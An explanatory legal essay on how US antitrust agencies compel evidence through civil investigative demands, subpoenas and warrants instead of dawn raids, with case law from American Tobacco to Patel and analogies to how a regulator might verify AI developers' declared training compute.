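# How US antitrust agencies gather evidence without administrative dawn raids, and what a compute verification regime could borrow

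## Dawn raids, the two US antitrust agencies and training compute

Antitrust law forbids companies to fix prices with rivals, monopolize a market by unfair means, or merge where the merger would seriously harm competition. The proof is usually in the companies' own emails, contracts and data, so enforcement authorities need a way to obtain records that a company would rather keep private or might even destroy. Many competition authorities can search a company's offices without warning and on their own authority, which lawyers call an administrative dawn raid. The two federal antitrust agencies in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, cannot do this in civil cases. They send written demands and hold up mergers until the answers arrive. In criminal cartel cases, the Justice Department can also ask a judge for a search warrant.

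A regulator that wanted to know how much computation a developer had used to train an AI model would face much the same difficulty. The developer keeps the logs, often owns the chips, and has a reason to understate the total wherever a high figure brings legal duties. Compute verification means checking the developer's statements against independent evidence. Nobody has run a full compute verification regime, but the US antitrust agencies have long experience of getting evidence from unwilling companies, mostly without surprise visits.

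### The European dawn raid

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, decides whether to raid a company. Regulation 1/2003, in the text on EUR-Lex (2009), requires the Commission to consult the national competition authority first, but EU law does not require a judge's approval to enter business premises. Some countries require a judge's approval before the police may help against a company that resists, but the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary. A national judge must always authorize the search of a private home. Inspectors may enter premises, read and copy business records, seal rooms and question staff. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021) extends this to servers, cloud services, laptops and phones, and obliges employees to help, for instance by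 running commands on the company's systems or blocking a colleague's account. The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors can enter and occupy offices without waiting for them. A company that refuses to submit risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, and the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the refusal lasts.

The Commission still needs grounds for suspicion, and the EU's courts can examine them afterwards. The Commission raided tyre manufacturers in 2024 after using AI to help analyse hundreds of thousands of public statements and earnings calls. According to White & Case's *Dawn Raid Analysis Quarterly* (2026), the court that heard Michelin's challenge accepted this analysis as sufficient grounds, at least for the main period under suspicion.

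Dawn raids are common. *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports a survey of 31 jurisdictions by the law firm A&O Shearman, in which 22 (71%) confirmed that their regulator had carried out dawn raids in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024. That figure probably includes raids that were not purely administrative, since the same article describes British raids for which the authority first obtained warrants. White & Case count 19 raids in Europe in the first quarter of 2026, two more than a year earlier. The European Commission carried out five in 2025. These are likely undercounts, because not every authority announces every raid.

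One of the Commission's five raids concerned foreign subsidies rather than antitrust. This was apparently the December raid on the Dublin headquarters of Temu, the Chinese online retailer. StartupCafe's *Temu, percheziționat la sediul european* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Commission has since accused Temu of failing to cooperate with the inspectors. Even after they enter a building, inspectors still depend on people who know where the records are.

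Some relevant records are kept outside a company's premises. The European Commission has been exploring a power to open company documents remotely, and the law firm A&O Shearman expected a legislative proposal before the end of 2026. The firm describes raids in the US as comparatively uncommon, though early in 2026 the Justice Department searched the premises of semiconductor companies on suspicion of price fixing. It used search warrants, which are a criminal enforcement tool in the US.

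### Two agencies, and two kinds of case

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share civil enforcement. Bush (2024), in *DOJ and FTC Antitrust Investigations*, a practice note for company lawyers, describes a "clearance" procedure by which the agencies decide at the outset which of them will take a case, so that they do not both investigate the same conduct. The Justice Department then goes to court, where it can ask a judge to stop a practice, block a merger or unwind one. The FTC seeks a cease-and-desist order, which works much like an injunction, in an administrative proceeding. Either agency can settle instead, the Justice Department through a consent decree, which a court issues as an order, and the FTC through a consent order.

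Civil cases cover most of antitrust, including mergers, monopolization, joint ventures and restrictions on distributors. Criminal cases have historically concerned only cartels, which are agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers, restrict output or rig bids. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, and individuals can go to prison. Which conduct is prosecuted as a crime is partly a matter of policy. Under the Biden administration, the Antitrust Division announced that it would also prosecute flagrant monopolization as a crime, and in October 2022 it obtained a guilty plea for attempted monopolization.

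The law requires less suspicion for a civil demand than for a criminal search. To issue a civil demand, an agency needs only reason to believe that the recipient has information relevant to its investigation. This is a very low bar, and no judge reviews the demand beforehand. To search premises in a criminal case, the Justice Department must show a federal magistrate judge probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime and that evidence of it is at that address. Bush notes that the department often relies on information from a cartel member who has confessed in return for leniency to show probable cause.

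The Justice Department may not use civil demands to run a criminal investigation, but it may give evidence from a civil investigation to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates suspected federal crimes and decides whether to indict. The department warns recipients of this on its demand forms.

### The US tools side by side

| Tool | Who issues it | What it reaches | Judge involved beforehand? | Company warned? |
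|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand (CID) | FTC or Justice Department | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | No | Yes, with a deadline |
| FTC subpoena | FTC | Documents and testimony | No | Yes |
| Special report order | FTC | Written answers to questions, often from a whole industry | No | Yes |
| Access order | FTC | Files of a company under investigation, for examination and copying | No | Yes |
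| Second request | Whichever agency reviews the merger | Documents and information from the merging companies | No | Yes, and the deal cannot close in the meantime |
| Grand jury subpoena | Justice Department, through a grand jury | Documents and testimony | Usually not | Yes |
| Search warrant | Magistrate judge, at the Justice Department's request | The premises and items it names, including computers | Yes | No |

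The search warrant is the only tool in the table that takes its targets by surprise and the only one that always needs a judge's approval first. (Wiretaps, which the Justice Department also uses against cartels, share both features.) Surprise and prior approval go together because the Constitution limits government searches. The Justice Department tends to use warrants early, before an interview or a subpoena can alert the targets. Agents usually serve a grand jury subpoena as they leave, to obtain anything they overlooked or that the company keeps elsewhere.

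In a search, agents go through the files themselves, whereas a company that receives a CID searches its own files, hands over what it finds and supplies an affidavit that nothing responsive is missing. Both agencies will negotiate over search terms and deadlines. A CID costs the government less than a search and is far less disruptive for the company, but it relies on the company to be honest about the files a guilty company would most want to hide.

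### What training compute is, and how to count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though not always, which is why some laws use a compute threshold to select models for scrutiny.

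No meter counts the operations directly. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommend an estimate from the hardware:

**training compute = number of accelerators × peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds**

Accelerators are the specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), used for training. Peak operations per second is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum for one chip. Utilization is the share of that peak the run achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models, because chips wait much of the time for data or for one another. Active seconds are the time the chips spend on the run.

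Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly what the model's size and training data imply. Over the same 67 days, 20% utilization would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 60% would give 5.7 × 10^25. The total therefore varies threefold across this range of utilization, the term that outsiders can see least well.

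The number of accelerators leaves the longest paper trail, and other companies hold much of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents that follow a chip from seller to data center: invoices, bills of lading, warehouse receiving reports, inventory logs and serial numbers. The paper is about smuggling, but the same documents would help establish how many chips a developer has. Inspectors can check these records by visiting, though they can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to ship chips to China and show inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers in their place. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would instead have to leave real chips out of its records, and the seller's records would be the obvious check on that. Even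 an accurate inventory gives only an upper limit on a particular run's compute, since it does not show how many of the chips the run used.

The peak speed that manufacturers publish for a chip depends on the number format. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that entered the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run, and left utilization unchanged, would roughly halve its declared compute. An investigator therefore needs the training configuration as well as the datasheet.

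The main evidence for utilization is the developer's own performance logs from the run and the scaling experiments that preceded it. These logs can be enormous. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. Averages are sensible for routine reporting, but they are easier to fake than 100,000 consistent logs, so an investigator with doubts would want the original logs preserved.

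Active seconds appear in the developer's job logs and, if it rents its chips, in the cloud provider's billing records. Electricity use is a rough outside check. None of these sources shows by itself what the chips were doing. A cluster may spend part of its time serving customers or running failed experiments, and Erben and colleagues would leave the failed experiments out of the count. A developer could therefore lower its total by relabelling part of the real run as a failed experiment, and hardware records alone would not expose this.

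A second method estimates total training compute from the model instead of the hardware. It multiplies the number of active parameters (the adjustable values the model uses at each step) by the number of training tokens (the small units of text it learns from), then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. However, developers guard these inputs more closely than facts about their hardware.

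### Declared and undeclared runs

A regulator has to check the compute figures for training runs that developers have declared, and also find runs that nobody has declared. Antitrust agencies do both kinds of work. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government, which then knows whom to question and about what, but cartels don't announce themselves, so the agencies have to find them first.

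When a developer declares a run, the regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that understated its total by a third would pass unnoticed, as would one that falsified the inputs to both calculations consistently. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own numbers cannot detect fraud, and that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware. Cloud providers' records would help, because providers keep them for their own billing. They would help less where the developer and the provider are closely tied or are the same company, and a developer could split a run among several providers.

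An undeclared training run has no reported figure to test and perhaps no known developer, so the search has to start with whoever controls enough chips. Erben and colleagues discuss making cloud providers identify their largest customers, having chip vendors report large sales, and mapping big clusters from public announcements, satellite images and energy use. Few organizations have clusters large enough for a frontier training run, which makes the search more manageable. But a map of clusters shows only who could have trained a large model, and establishing that someone did requires records from a particular data center or an employee willing to talk.

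## Why US civil agencies cannot search a business on their own authority

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for any warrant. It covers business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Supreme Court traced the protection of businesses to the colonial period, when merchants resented the broad powers customs officials had to search for smuggled goods.

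The Fourth Amendment permits civil inspections. Fire and safety inspectors routinely visit American businesses, sometimes without warning. If a business objects, the government generally needs a warrant or must let someone neutral review the demand before penalizing the business for refusing. The antitrust agencies are further limited because Congress has not given them the power to enter premises by force in a civil case. The Supreme Court set the constitutional rules for document demands first and for entry to buildings later.

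### Demands for papers

The FTC once tried to get something close to a search of company files. The 1914 act that created it lets it access and copy the documentary evidence of any corporation under investigation "at all reasonable times". In the early 1920s the FTC was investigating the tobacco trade, partly at the Senate's request and partly because of complaints that manufacturers were controlling resale prices. It demanded every letter and telegram that the American Tobacco Company had exchanged with its wholesale customers during 1921. From a second manufacturer, P. Lorillard, it also wanted correspondence with salesmen and trade associations. The companies refused to open their files on those terms, and the Attorney General asked a court to compel them.

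In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to give the FTC unrestricted access to companies' papers. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that only "the most explicit language" would persuade the Court that Congress had meant to authorize "fishing expeditions into private papers". He read the statute as giving access only to documentary *evidence*, so the FTC had to show some ground for thinking that the papers it wanted were relevant. If it distrusted the companies' own selection of relevant papers, it had to offer some evidence that the selection was wrong. This was difficult because the best evidence that a company had held back relevant letters would usually be the letters themselves, which the FTC did not have.

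Holmes interpreted the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether Congress could grant a wider power. The Supreme Court was still hostile to open-ended inquiries twelve years later. In *Jones v. SEC* (1936), it compared an investigation without specified grounds to a search warrant without specific facts, and held that both were unlawful from the start.

The Court became much more accommodating toward agencies in the 1940s. The Labor Department official who enforced the federal wage and hour law had subpoenaed two newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered them and whether they were breaking it. The publishers argued that the First Amendment exempted newspapers from the law and that, even if it didn't, a court had to decide whether the law covered them before it could enforce the subpoenas.

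The publishers lost on both points in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), where the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an actual search from a "constructive" one. No officer had tried to enter the publishers' offices or go through their files against their will. The official had asked for specified records, the publishers had declined, and a judge had heard their objections. The subpoena therefore did not require probable cause in the sense that applies to warrants. A court needed only to find that Congress had authorized the investigation, that its purpose was one Congress could lawfully pursue, and that the documents were relevant. The official did not need a pending charge, because the subpoena was meant to help determine whether to bring one.

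The ruling on coverage matters wherever a law applies only above some threshold. Justice Wiley Rutledge reasoned that companies could stop most investigations at the outset if they could insist on a trial about coverage before handing over any records. By the same logic, if Congress had authorized the inquiry, a developer could not withhold its training records merely by asserting that its model fell below a compute threshold. The decision was also directly relevant to the FTC because the wage law had borrowed its subpoena provisions from the FTC's statute.

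The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and a federal appeals court had turned the order into a decree. The producers reported that they had complied, and the FTC accepted their reports. A little over four years later, in September 1947, it demanded new, far more detailed reports, including prices, terms of sale and freight rates going back to January 1944. Two companies, Morton Salt and International Salt, replied that they had already reported and doubted that the FTC could demand more. The government sued to obtain the reports and collect a penalty of $100 a day.

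The FTC had no evidence that either company had gone back to its old ways. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), Justice Robert Jackson conceded that it had at most a suspicion, "or let us say a curiosity", and was prepared to assume that it was fishing. He saw nothing wrong with that. Courts may not go fishing because their job is to decide disputes that others bring to them, but an agency's job includes finding violations. Jackson compared the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or simply because it wants assurance that nobody has committed one. Under the *Morton Salt* test, a court will enforce an agency's demand for corporate information if:

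1. the inquiry is within the agency's authority;
2. the demand is not too indefinite; and
3. the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

An agency can meet all three conditions without suspecting the company of anything. But Jackson, citing *American Tobacco*, wrote that a demand can be so sweeping and so unrelated to the agency's inquiry that it exceeds the power to investigate. One of the salt companies had warned that if the FTC could demand any report it liked, it could make car manufacturers submit cars. Jackson replied that the FTC's power stopped "considerably short" of that.

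Jackson was less patient with the companies' tactics, since neither had asked the FTC to narrow or explain its order before refusing it. He wrote that a company that wants a court to find a demand excessive should first make a reasonable effort to get the agency to moderate it. Negotiating first is therefore sensible for almost any recipient. The companies also feared that the government might delay going to court while ruinous penalties built up. Jackson left that problem for another case, though he doubted that judges would be powerless to deal with it.

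### Entry to premises

Norman See refused to let a Seattle fire inspector into his locked commercial warehouse. The inspector was on a routine round of the city's buildings, with no warrant and no particular reason to think that See had broken the fire code. Seattle prosecuted See for the refusal, and a court convicted him and imposed a suspended fine of $100.

In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, relying largely on the subpoena cases. An agency may issue a subpoena by itself, but its officer cannot enforce it on the spot, and the recipient can ask a judge to review it before facing any penalty. Justice Byron White thought that if these limits applied to a demand for papers, they also had to apply to an inspector entering the premises. Officials must therefore use some kind of warrant procedure to enter, without consent, areas of a business that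 are not open to the public.

Three justices dissented. Justice Tom Clark warned that the ruling, together with a companion case about homes, would cripple health and fire inspection. He cited Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary and occupants had refused entry in 2,540 of 16,171 cases, or about one in six. He also cited San Francisco, where the law required householders to let inspectors in and there had been fewer than ten refusals in a year. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns householders, who risk less by refusing an inspector than a business that has to deal with the same city for years.

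The next question was whether Congress could override *See* by giving inspectors an explicit right of entry. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 appeared to do so, authorizing inspectors to enter workplaces "without delay and at reasonable times". In September 1975 an inspector visited Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. The inspector said no one had, and that the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him into the working area. The government later obtained a court order for the inspection, but Barlow refused to obey it while he challenged the law.

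In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three and struck down the act to the extent that it authorized inspections without a warrant or an equivalent. The Labor Department had argued that requiring warrants would eliminate surprise, because employers could hide safety violations while the inspector went to find a judge. Justice White answered that the inspector could get a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without the employer's knowledge, and then return unannounced. He also expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant, since the department had shown no widespread pattern of refusal. He admitted in a footnote that the decision might encourage more businesses to refuse.

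The warrant that White had in mind is much easier to obtain than a criminal one, because the agency does not need probable cause to believe that the particular business has broken the law. It can show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The safety agency, for example, selected workplaces by the accident record of each industry and the number of employees exposed. The judge checks that the statute authorizes the inspection and that the choice of target follows the plan, and the owner learns from the warrant what the inspector may look at. This prevents an inspector from picking out a business because of a grudge, but the agency can still inspect companies it has no reason to suspect.

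Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He argued that the framers of the Fourth Amendment had feared overreaching warrants more than warrantless searches, so it made little sense to protect businesses by inventing a warrant that needed no real suspicion. He would have asked only whether routine inspections were reasonable, and would have upheld them. His historical argument has some force, but the majority's rule, unlike his, requires someone outside the agency to approve an inspection before the inspector enters.

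*Barlow's* also addressed records, which matter more than machinery in an antitrust case. The Labor Department claimed that its inspectors could review any records directly related to an inspection, again without a warrant. The Court rejected this claim and noted that the scope of a search needs to be defined with particular care when documents are involved.

### Closely regulated industries

Some businesses get less protection. In the early 1970s, the Supreme Court held that liquor and firearms dealers accept close government supervision when they enter the trade, and so cannot expect much privacy from inspectors. It later extended this reasoning to mining. The Court explained this exception most fully in a case about a Brooklyn junkyard.

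On November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's yard, where he dismantled cars and sold the parts. They had no warrant and had apparently picked the yard from a list. New York law required Burger to hold a license and keep a "police book" listing the vehicles and parts on hand. He had neither. The officers checked vehicles and parts in the yard against a police computer, using their identification numbers, and found that some were stolen. New York's highest court held that the law allowing such inspections was unconstitutional because it was really a means of finding evidence of crime.

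The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) disagreed. Once an industry counts as closely regulated, the government may inspect without a warrant if it meets three conditions:

1. **It has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.** Thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in New York in 1976, and junkyards were a major market for stolen parts.
2. **Inspections without a warrant are necessary to the regulatory scheme.** Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so inspectors have to arrive often and unannounced.
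3. **The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant.** It has to make owners aware that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion. New York's law allowed inspections only during business hours, and only of the required records and of the vehicles and parts that those records should list.

The Court did not object that police officers carried out the inspection or that it led to criminal charges. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law, as long as the regulatory scheme is genuine.

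Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that junkyards were not closely regulated, since they had to do little more than register, pay a fee and keep records. New York City imposed similar or stricter rules on bowling alleys, laundries and coffeehouses, so on the majority's reasoning few businesses would still have the right to insist on a warrant. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the *New York v. Burger* exception under the state's own constitution, which can protect businesses more than the federal one does.

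The federal exception has since narrowed. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued and won in the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that an officer could arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing to show the register. Before facing a penalty, the owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker, who need not be a judge in an ordinary court, review the demand. This places little burden on the police, because an officer can fill in a simple subpoena form without probable cause, and a review takes place only if the hotel objects. The city replied that hotels would use the delay to falsify their registers. Sotomayor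 answered that this risk exists under any record-keeping law, that the police could still get an *ex parte* warrant for a surprise inspection, and that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Each posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", Sotomayor wrote, and nothing inherent in running a hotel did. Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed *Burger*'s second and third conditions, because inspections without review were unnecessary and the police could inspect any hotel as often as they liked. *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, a commentary Little wrote on the day of the decision,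 interprets the ruling as restricting the earlier doctrine. That seems right, because a modest set of licensing rules had been enough under *Burger*, whereas *Patel* puts much more weight on whether the business is dangerous in itself.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought it reasonable to let police inspect a motel's guest register because they could not enter any private part of the motel to do it. The majority replied that, without review, an officer could inspect the register ten times a day for three months, find nothing wrong, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next inspection.

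An industry does not need a long history to count as closely regulated. *Burger* repeated an earlier warning that a strict test of age would produce absurd results, because nuclear power could then never qualify, so the AI industry's youth would not by itself disqualify its data centers. *Patel* is relevant to records that one business keeps about another party. The federal appeals court had reasoned that the register was the hotel's own property, although it described the guests. On that view, a cloud provider could insist on review before handing over billing records about a developer. *Patel* did not raise the question of whether the developer could also object, because no guest was suing.

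### The power that Congress has not granted

The Constitution therefore leaves room for a civil antitrust inspection, even a surprise one, but no statute gives the agencies that power. Congress grants entry powers explicitly when it wants to. The wage law in *Oklahoma Press* allowed officials to "enter and inspect" workplaces and records, and the safety law in *Barlow's* was just as direct. The FTC's statute gives it access to documentary evidence, but if a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court for an order. After *American Tobacco*, a judge would be unlikely to read that provision as allowing forced entry. (The FTC now uses it through access orders, which are written demands.) The Antitrust Division's main civil power comes from the Antitrust Civil Process Act of 1962, which provides for CIDs.

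If Congress did pass an entry statute, the agencies would still need a warrant from a judge in most cases, as the Labor Department did in the Pocatello case. They could get this administrative warrant without showing probable cause in the criminal sense, and could then arrive unannounced. That would be fairly close to a European dawn raid, except that a judge would have to approve it first.

Even with such a statute, antitrust investigators would probably need specific evidence of a violation, which they may not have early in an investigation. *Barlow's* also allows inspections under a neutral selection plan, but such plans suit routine inspections of factories or warehouses, and antitrust investigators usually choose a company because they suspect it. Companies would also argue that the inspections were really criminal searches, since price fixing is a crime and *Patel* describes administrative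 searches as ones whose primary purpose is something other than general crime control. The government could cite *Burger* in reply, but that case involved junkyards that New York licensed, and most companies that fix prices need no license from an antitrust agency.

Inspection could instead be a condition of a license. In *See*, the Court expressly declined to question licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, and left challenges to them to be decided case by case. A company that needs a license has a strong reason to cooperate, so the inspector has less need of force.

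If an agency has no warrant and no permission it could withhold from a business, its investigator has no more right to enter the private parts of that business than any member of the public. Unless the company invites the investigator in, the agency has to put its questions in writing.

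## Issuing a civil demand for records and enforcing it in court

The Justice Department's CID and the FTC's CID, subpoena and special report order overlap a good deal but differ in the kinds of evidence they can compel and in who rules on a company's objections.

### Why the Justice Department needed a civil demand

Before 1962, the Antitrust Division could not compel a company to produce documents in a civil investigation. It could request them, but the company could refuse. It could use grand jury subpoenas if it was investigating a crime, but in 1958 the Supreme Court warned prosecutors not to use criminal procedures to collect evidence for a civil case. Otherwise, the Division had to sue on thin evidence and then use court discovery to determine whether the suit was justified.

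The *Antitrust Civil Process Act* (1962) created the civil investigative demand (CID), which at first let the Justice Department obtain only documents, and only from a company that was itself under investigation. The department could not use it to question anyone, or to get records from the company's customers, suppliers and competitors, who often know a lot and have less reason to hide it.

Congress removed most of these limits in 1976. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, Congress struck out the words "under investigation", so the department could send a CID to anyone who might have relevant material. It also let the department demand written answers and oral testimony, serve CIDs abroad, and investigate mergers that companies were still preparing. Until then, companies could argue that the department had nothing to investigate because a merger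 that had not happened could not have broken the law. Since 1980, the department has also been able to demand material that a company obtained from an opponent in other litigation, but it must send the opponent a copy of the demand and allow 20 days for an objection.

The 1962 version would be a poor model for compute verification. It would let a regulator demand a developer's own documents but not its cloud provider's billing records or its chip supplier's sales records, which are the best checks on what the developer says.

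### What each instrument can compel

| Instrument | What it can compel | Who can receive it | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department CID | Documents, written answers, oral testimony | Anyone who may have relevant material | The Attorney General or the head of the Antitrust Division |
| FTC CID | Documents, physical objects, written reports and answers, oral testimony | Anyone who may have relevant material | A commissioner, under a resolution of the Commission |
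| FTC subpoena | Documents and testimony | Witnesses and holders of documents | A commissioner, under a resolution of the Commission |
| Special report order | Written reports and answers to specific questions | Any person, partnership or corporation, suspected or not | The Commission, with a commissioner's signature |

An FTC lawyer can choose among the agency's three instruments in an antitrust case but must use a CID in a consumer protection case, which concerns unfair or deceptive practices. Congress created the FTC's CID in 1980 for consumer protection cases and extended it to antitrust in 1994, as the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* show.

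A subpoena can obtain existing documents and testimony about them, but only a CID or a special report order can make a company calculate a new figure. If no document in a developer's files states how many chip-hours it used in March, a written question under either one obliges the company to calculate the number and swear to it. The advantage of a subpoena is that the FTC can use it to take a deposition with notice to the companies under investigation, which may cross-examine the witness as they would at trial.

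The 1994 amendment also let the FTC demand "tangible things", including electronic storage media, and the agency's rules allow it to test and sample what it receives. The Justice Department's CID has no equivalent. The warning in *Morton Salt* that car manufacturers might have to submit cars now seems less far-fetched, and a server or storage drive is easier to hand over than a car. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that the object was relevant to an investigation under its own statutes.

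Special report orders require the least suspicion, because the FTC can use them for a study or survey as well as an investigation. It can ask every large company in an industry the same questions and compare the answers. An unusual answer may be worth a closer look, although the companies can all make the same mistake.

Only senior officials at each agency can approve these demands. At the Justice Department, the Attorney General or the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Antitrust Division must approve each CID. At the FTC, a commissioner must sign every subpoena and every demand for information, and the statute forbids the Commission to delegate this to staff.

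### Drafting and serving a demand

Suppose the FTC is investigating whether a large cloud provider uses exclusive contracts to stop AI developers from renting chips elsewhere. It sends a civil investigative demand (CID) for records to one of the developers, which it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The FTC's rules for investigations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), set out the procedure. A later amendment, the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice*, changed these steps only by adding the agency's chief technology officer and that officer's deputy to the list of officials who may change the terms of a demand or extend a deadline. These two may be the most useful officials on the list when a demand concerns computer logs.

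The FTC's commissioners first vote on a resolution authorizing compulsory demands. The resolution describes the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, but it doesn't have to name a company. The FTC can meet its duty to explain an investigation's purpose by sending a copy of the resolution. In 2021 the FTC adopted several resolutions that each cover a category of conduct for ten years, so in many investigations the commissioners have already voted and staff need only one commissioner's signature to issue a demand.

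The CID has to describe each class of documents clearly enough for the developer to identify them. "All records about computing" would fail this test, and would bring the FTC far too many logs if the developer took it literally. "All contracts for renting GPUs that were in force at any time since January 1, 2025, with the monthly invoices" would probably pass. The FTC might add a written question asking how many GPU-hours the developer rented from each provider in each month. The answer would combine two of the four terms in the training compute formula, the number of chips and the time, but would not show which hours went into any particular training run.

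The CID must also set a return date that gives the developer a reasonable time to collect the material. It must name a custodian, the FTC employee who will take charge of the material. When the developer delivers the documents, someone who knows how they were gathered must swear that the developer has produced everything the CID asked for. The developer must also answer each question separately and under oath, or give its reasons for objecting.

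If the FTC wants testimony from the company and not from a particular employee, it lists the topics and the company chooses who will speak. The company is bound by what that person says. The person must testify about whatever the company could reasonably find out, so the company can't avoid the questions by sending someone who knows nothing. When the FTC takes testimony under a CID, only the witness, the witness's lawyer, agency staff and a stenographer are in the room. The lawyer may object, but the witness still has to answer unless a legal privilege applies. A witness can refuse to answer on grounds of self-incrimination, but the FTC can then ask the Attorney General to approve an order that grants immunity and compels the answer.

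Inside the United States, an investigator can serve the CID by giving it to an executive, leaving it at the company's main office or sending it by registered or certified mail. If the developer is abroad, the FTC must follow the federal court rules for service in a foreign country, which may mean going through that country's authorities. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can then enforce the demand, but only if the developer has enough connection with the United States to give US courts jurisdiction. The Justice Department's CID works the same way. A foreign developer with no US business might therefore receive a demand that no US judge would enforce. If the developer rented chips from an American cloud provider, the FTC could send the provider a CID instead.

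### Meeting the staff and petitioning to quash

The developer must meet FTC staff, in person or by telephone, within 14 days of receiving the CID, or before the deadline for a petition to quash if that comes first. Officials can excuse the developer from the meeting or postpone it by up to 30 days. The developer has to bring people who know how it keeps its records, including someone familiar with its electronic systems if the demand covers electronic data. This requirement is sensible because an engineer can tell the FTC within minutes that one table holds the figures the agency wants, while lawyers alone might spend weeks arguing about millions of log files.

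The FTC's rules now require the negotiation that Justice Jackson urged in *Morton Salt*. The Commission will not consider a petition to quash from a company that did not first meet to negotiate and, except in extraordinary circumstances, it considers only the objections the company raised at that meeting. Most disputes probably end at this stage, because senior officials can narrow the demand in writing or give the company more time without going back to the commissioners.

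A company that still objects can file a petition to quash within 20 days of service, or before the return date if that is sooner. The petition may not exceed 5,000 words. While it is pending, the time to comply stops running for the parts of the demand that the company challenges, but the company must comply with the rest. FTC staff can send the commissioners a reply without showing it to the company.

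The FTC overhauled this procedure in 2012, simplifying how petitions are resolved and tightening the deadlines for the Commission's rulings (Federal Register, 2012). It revised the rules again in 2015, and the Commission now has 40 days to rule on a petition. Both the petition and the ruling become public, apart from confidential details. A company may therefore comply with a demand it objects to rather than let its investors and customers learn that the FTC is investigating.

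A company that objects to an FTC demand must petition the FTC itself. The recipient of a Justice Department CID has the same 20 days to object, but petitions a federal district court, so a judge is involved much earlier. The company can argue that the CID fails to meet the statute's requirements or violates a constitutional or other legal right. The department may not use a CID to obtain material that the law would protect from a grand jury subpoena, or from ordinary civil discovery where discovery standards are appropriate for a CID.

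If the FTC served its CID on March 2, the developer would have to meet staff by March 16 and file any petition by March 22, and the Commission would have until May 1 to decide. In those two months, before any judge had seen the dispute, a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B could nearly finish that model's training run. Written demands are therefore better for reconstructing a run afterwards than for catching one in progress, and they work only if the logs still exist. The FTC can demand that a company preserve records while an investigation continues, but that duty ends if staff send the company nothing in writing for twelve months, even if they have not announced that the investigation is over.

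### When a company refuses

Neither agency can enforce a CID by itself. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to petition a federal district court where the company is located or does business. The judge applies the *Morton Salt* test, which the agency can meet without any evidence of wrongdoing. If the company still refuses after the judge orders it to comply, the court can punish it for contempt. The FTC enforces its subpoenas and access orders through the courts in much the same way.

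A company that openly refuses a civil investigative demand (CID) and explains why risks little until a judge has ruled. Pretending to comply is much riskier, because the Antitrust Civil Process Act of 1962 amended the criminal law so that anyone who deliberately conceals, alters or destroys documents to evade a Justice Department CID can go to prison.

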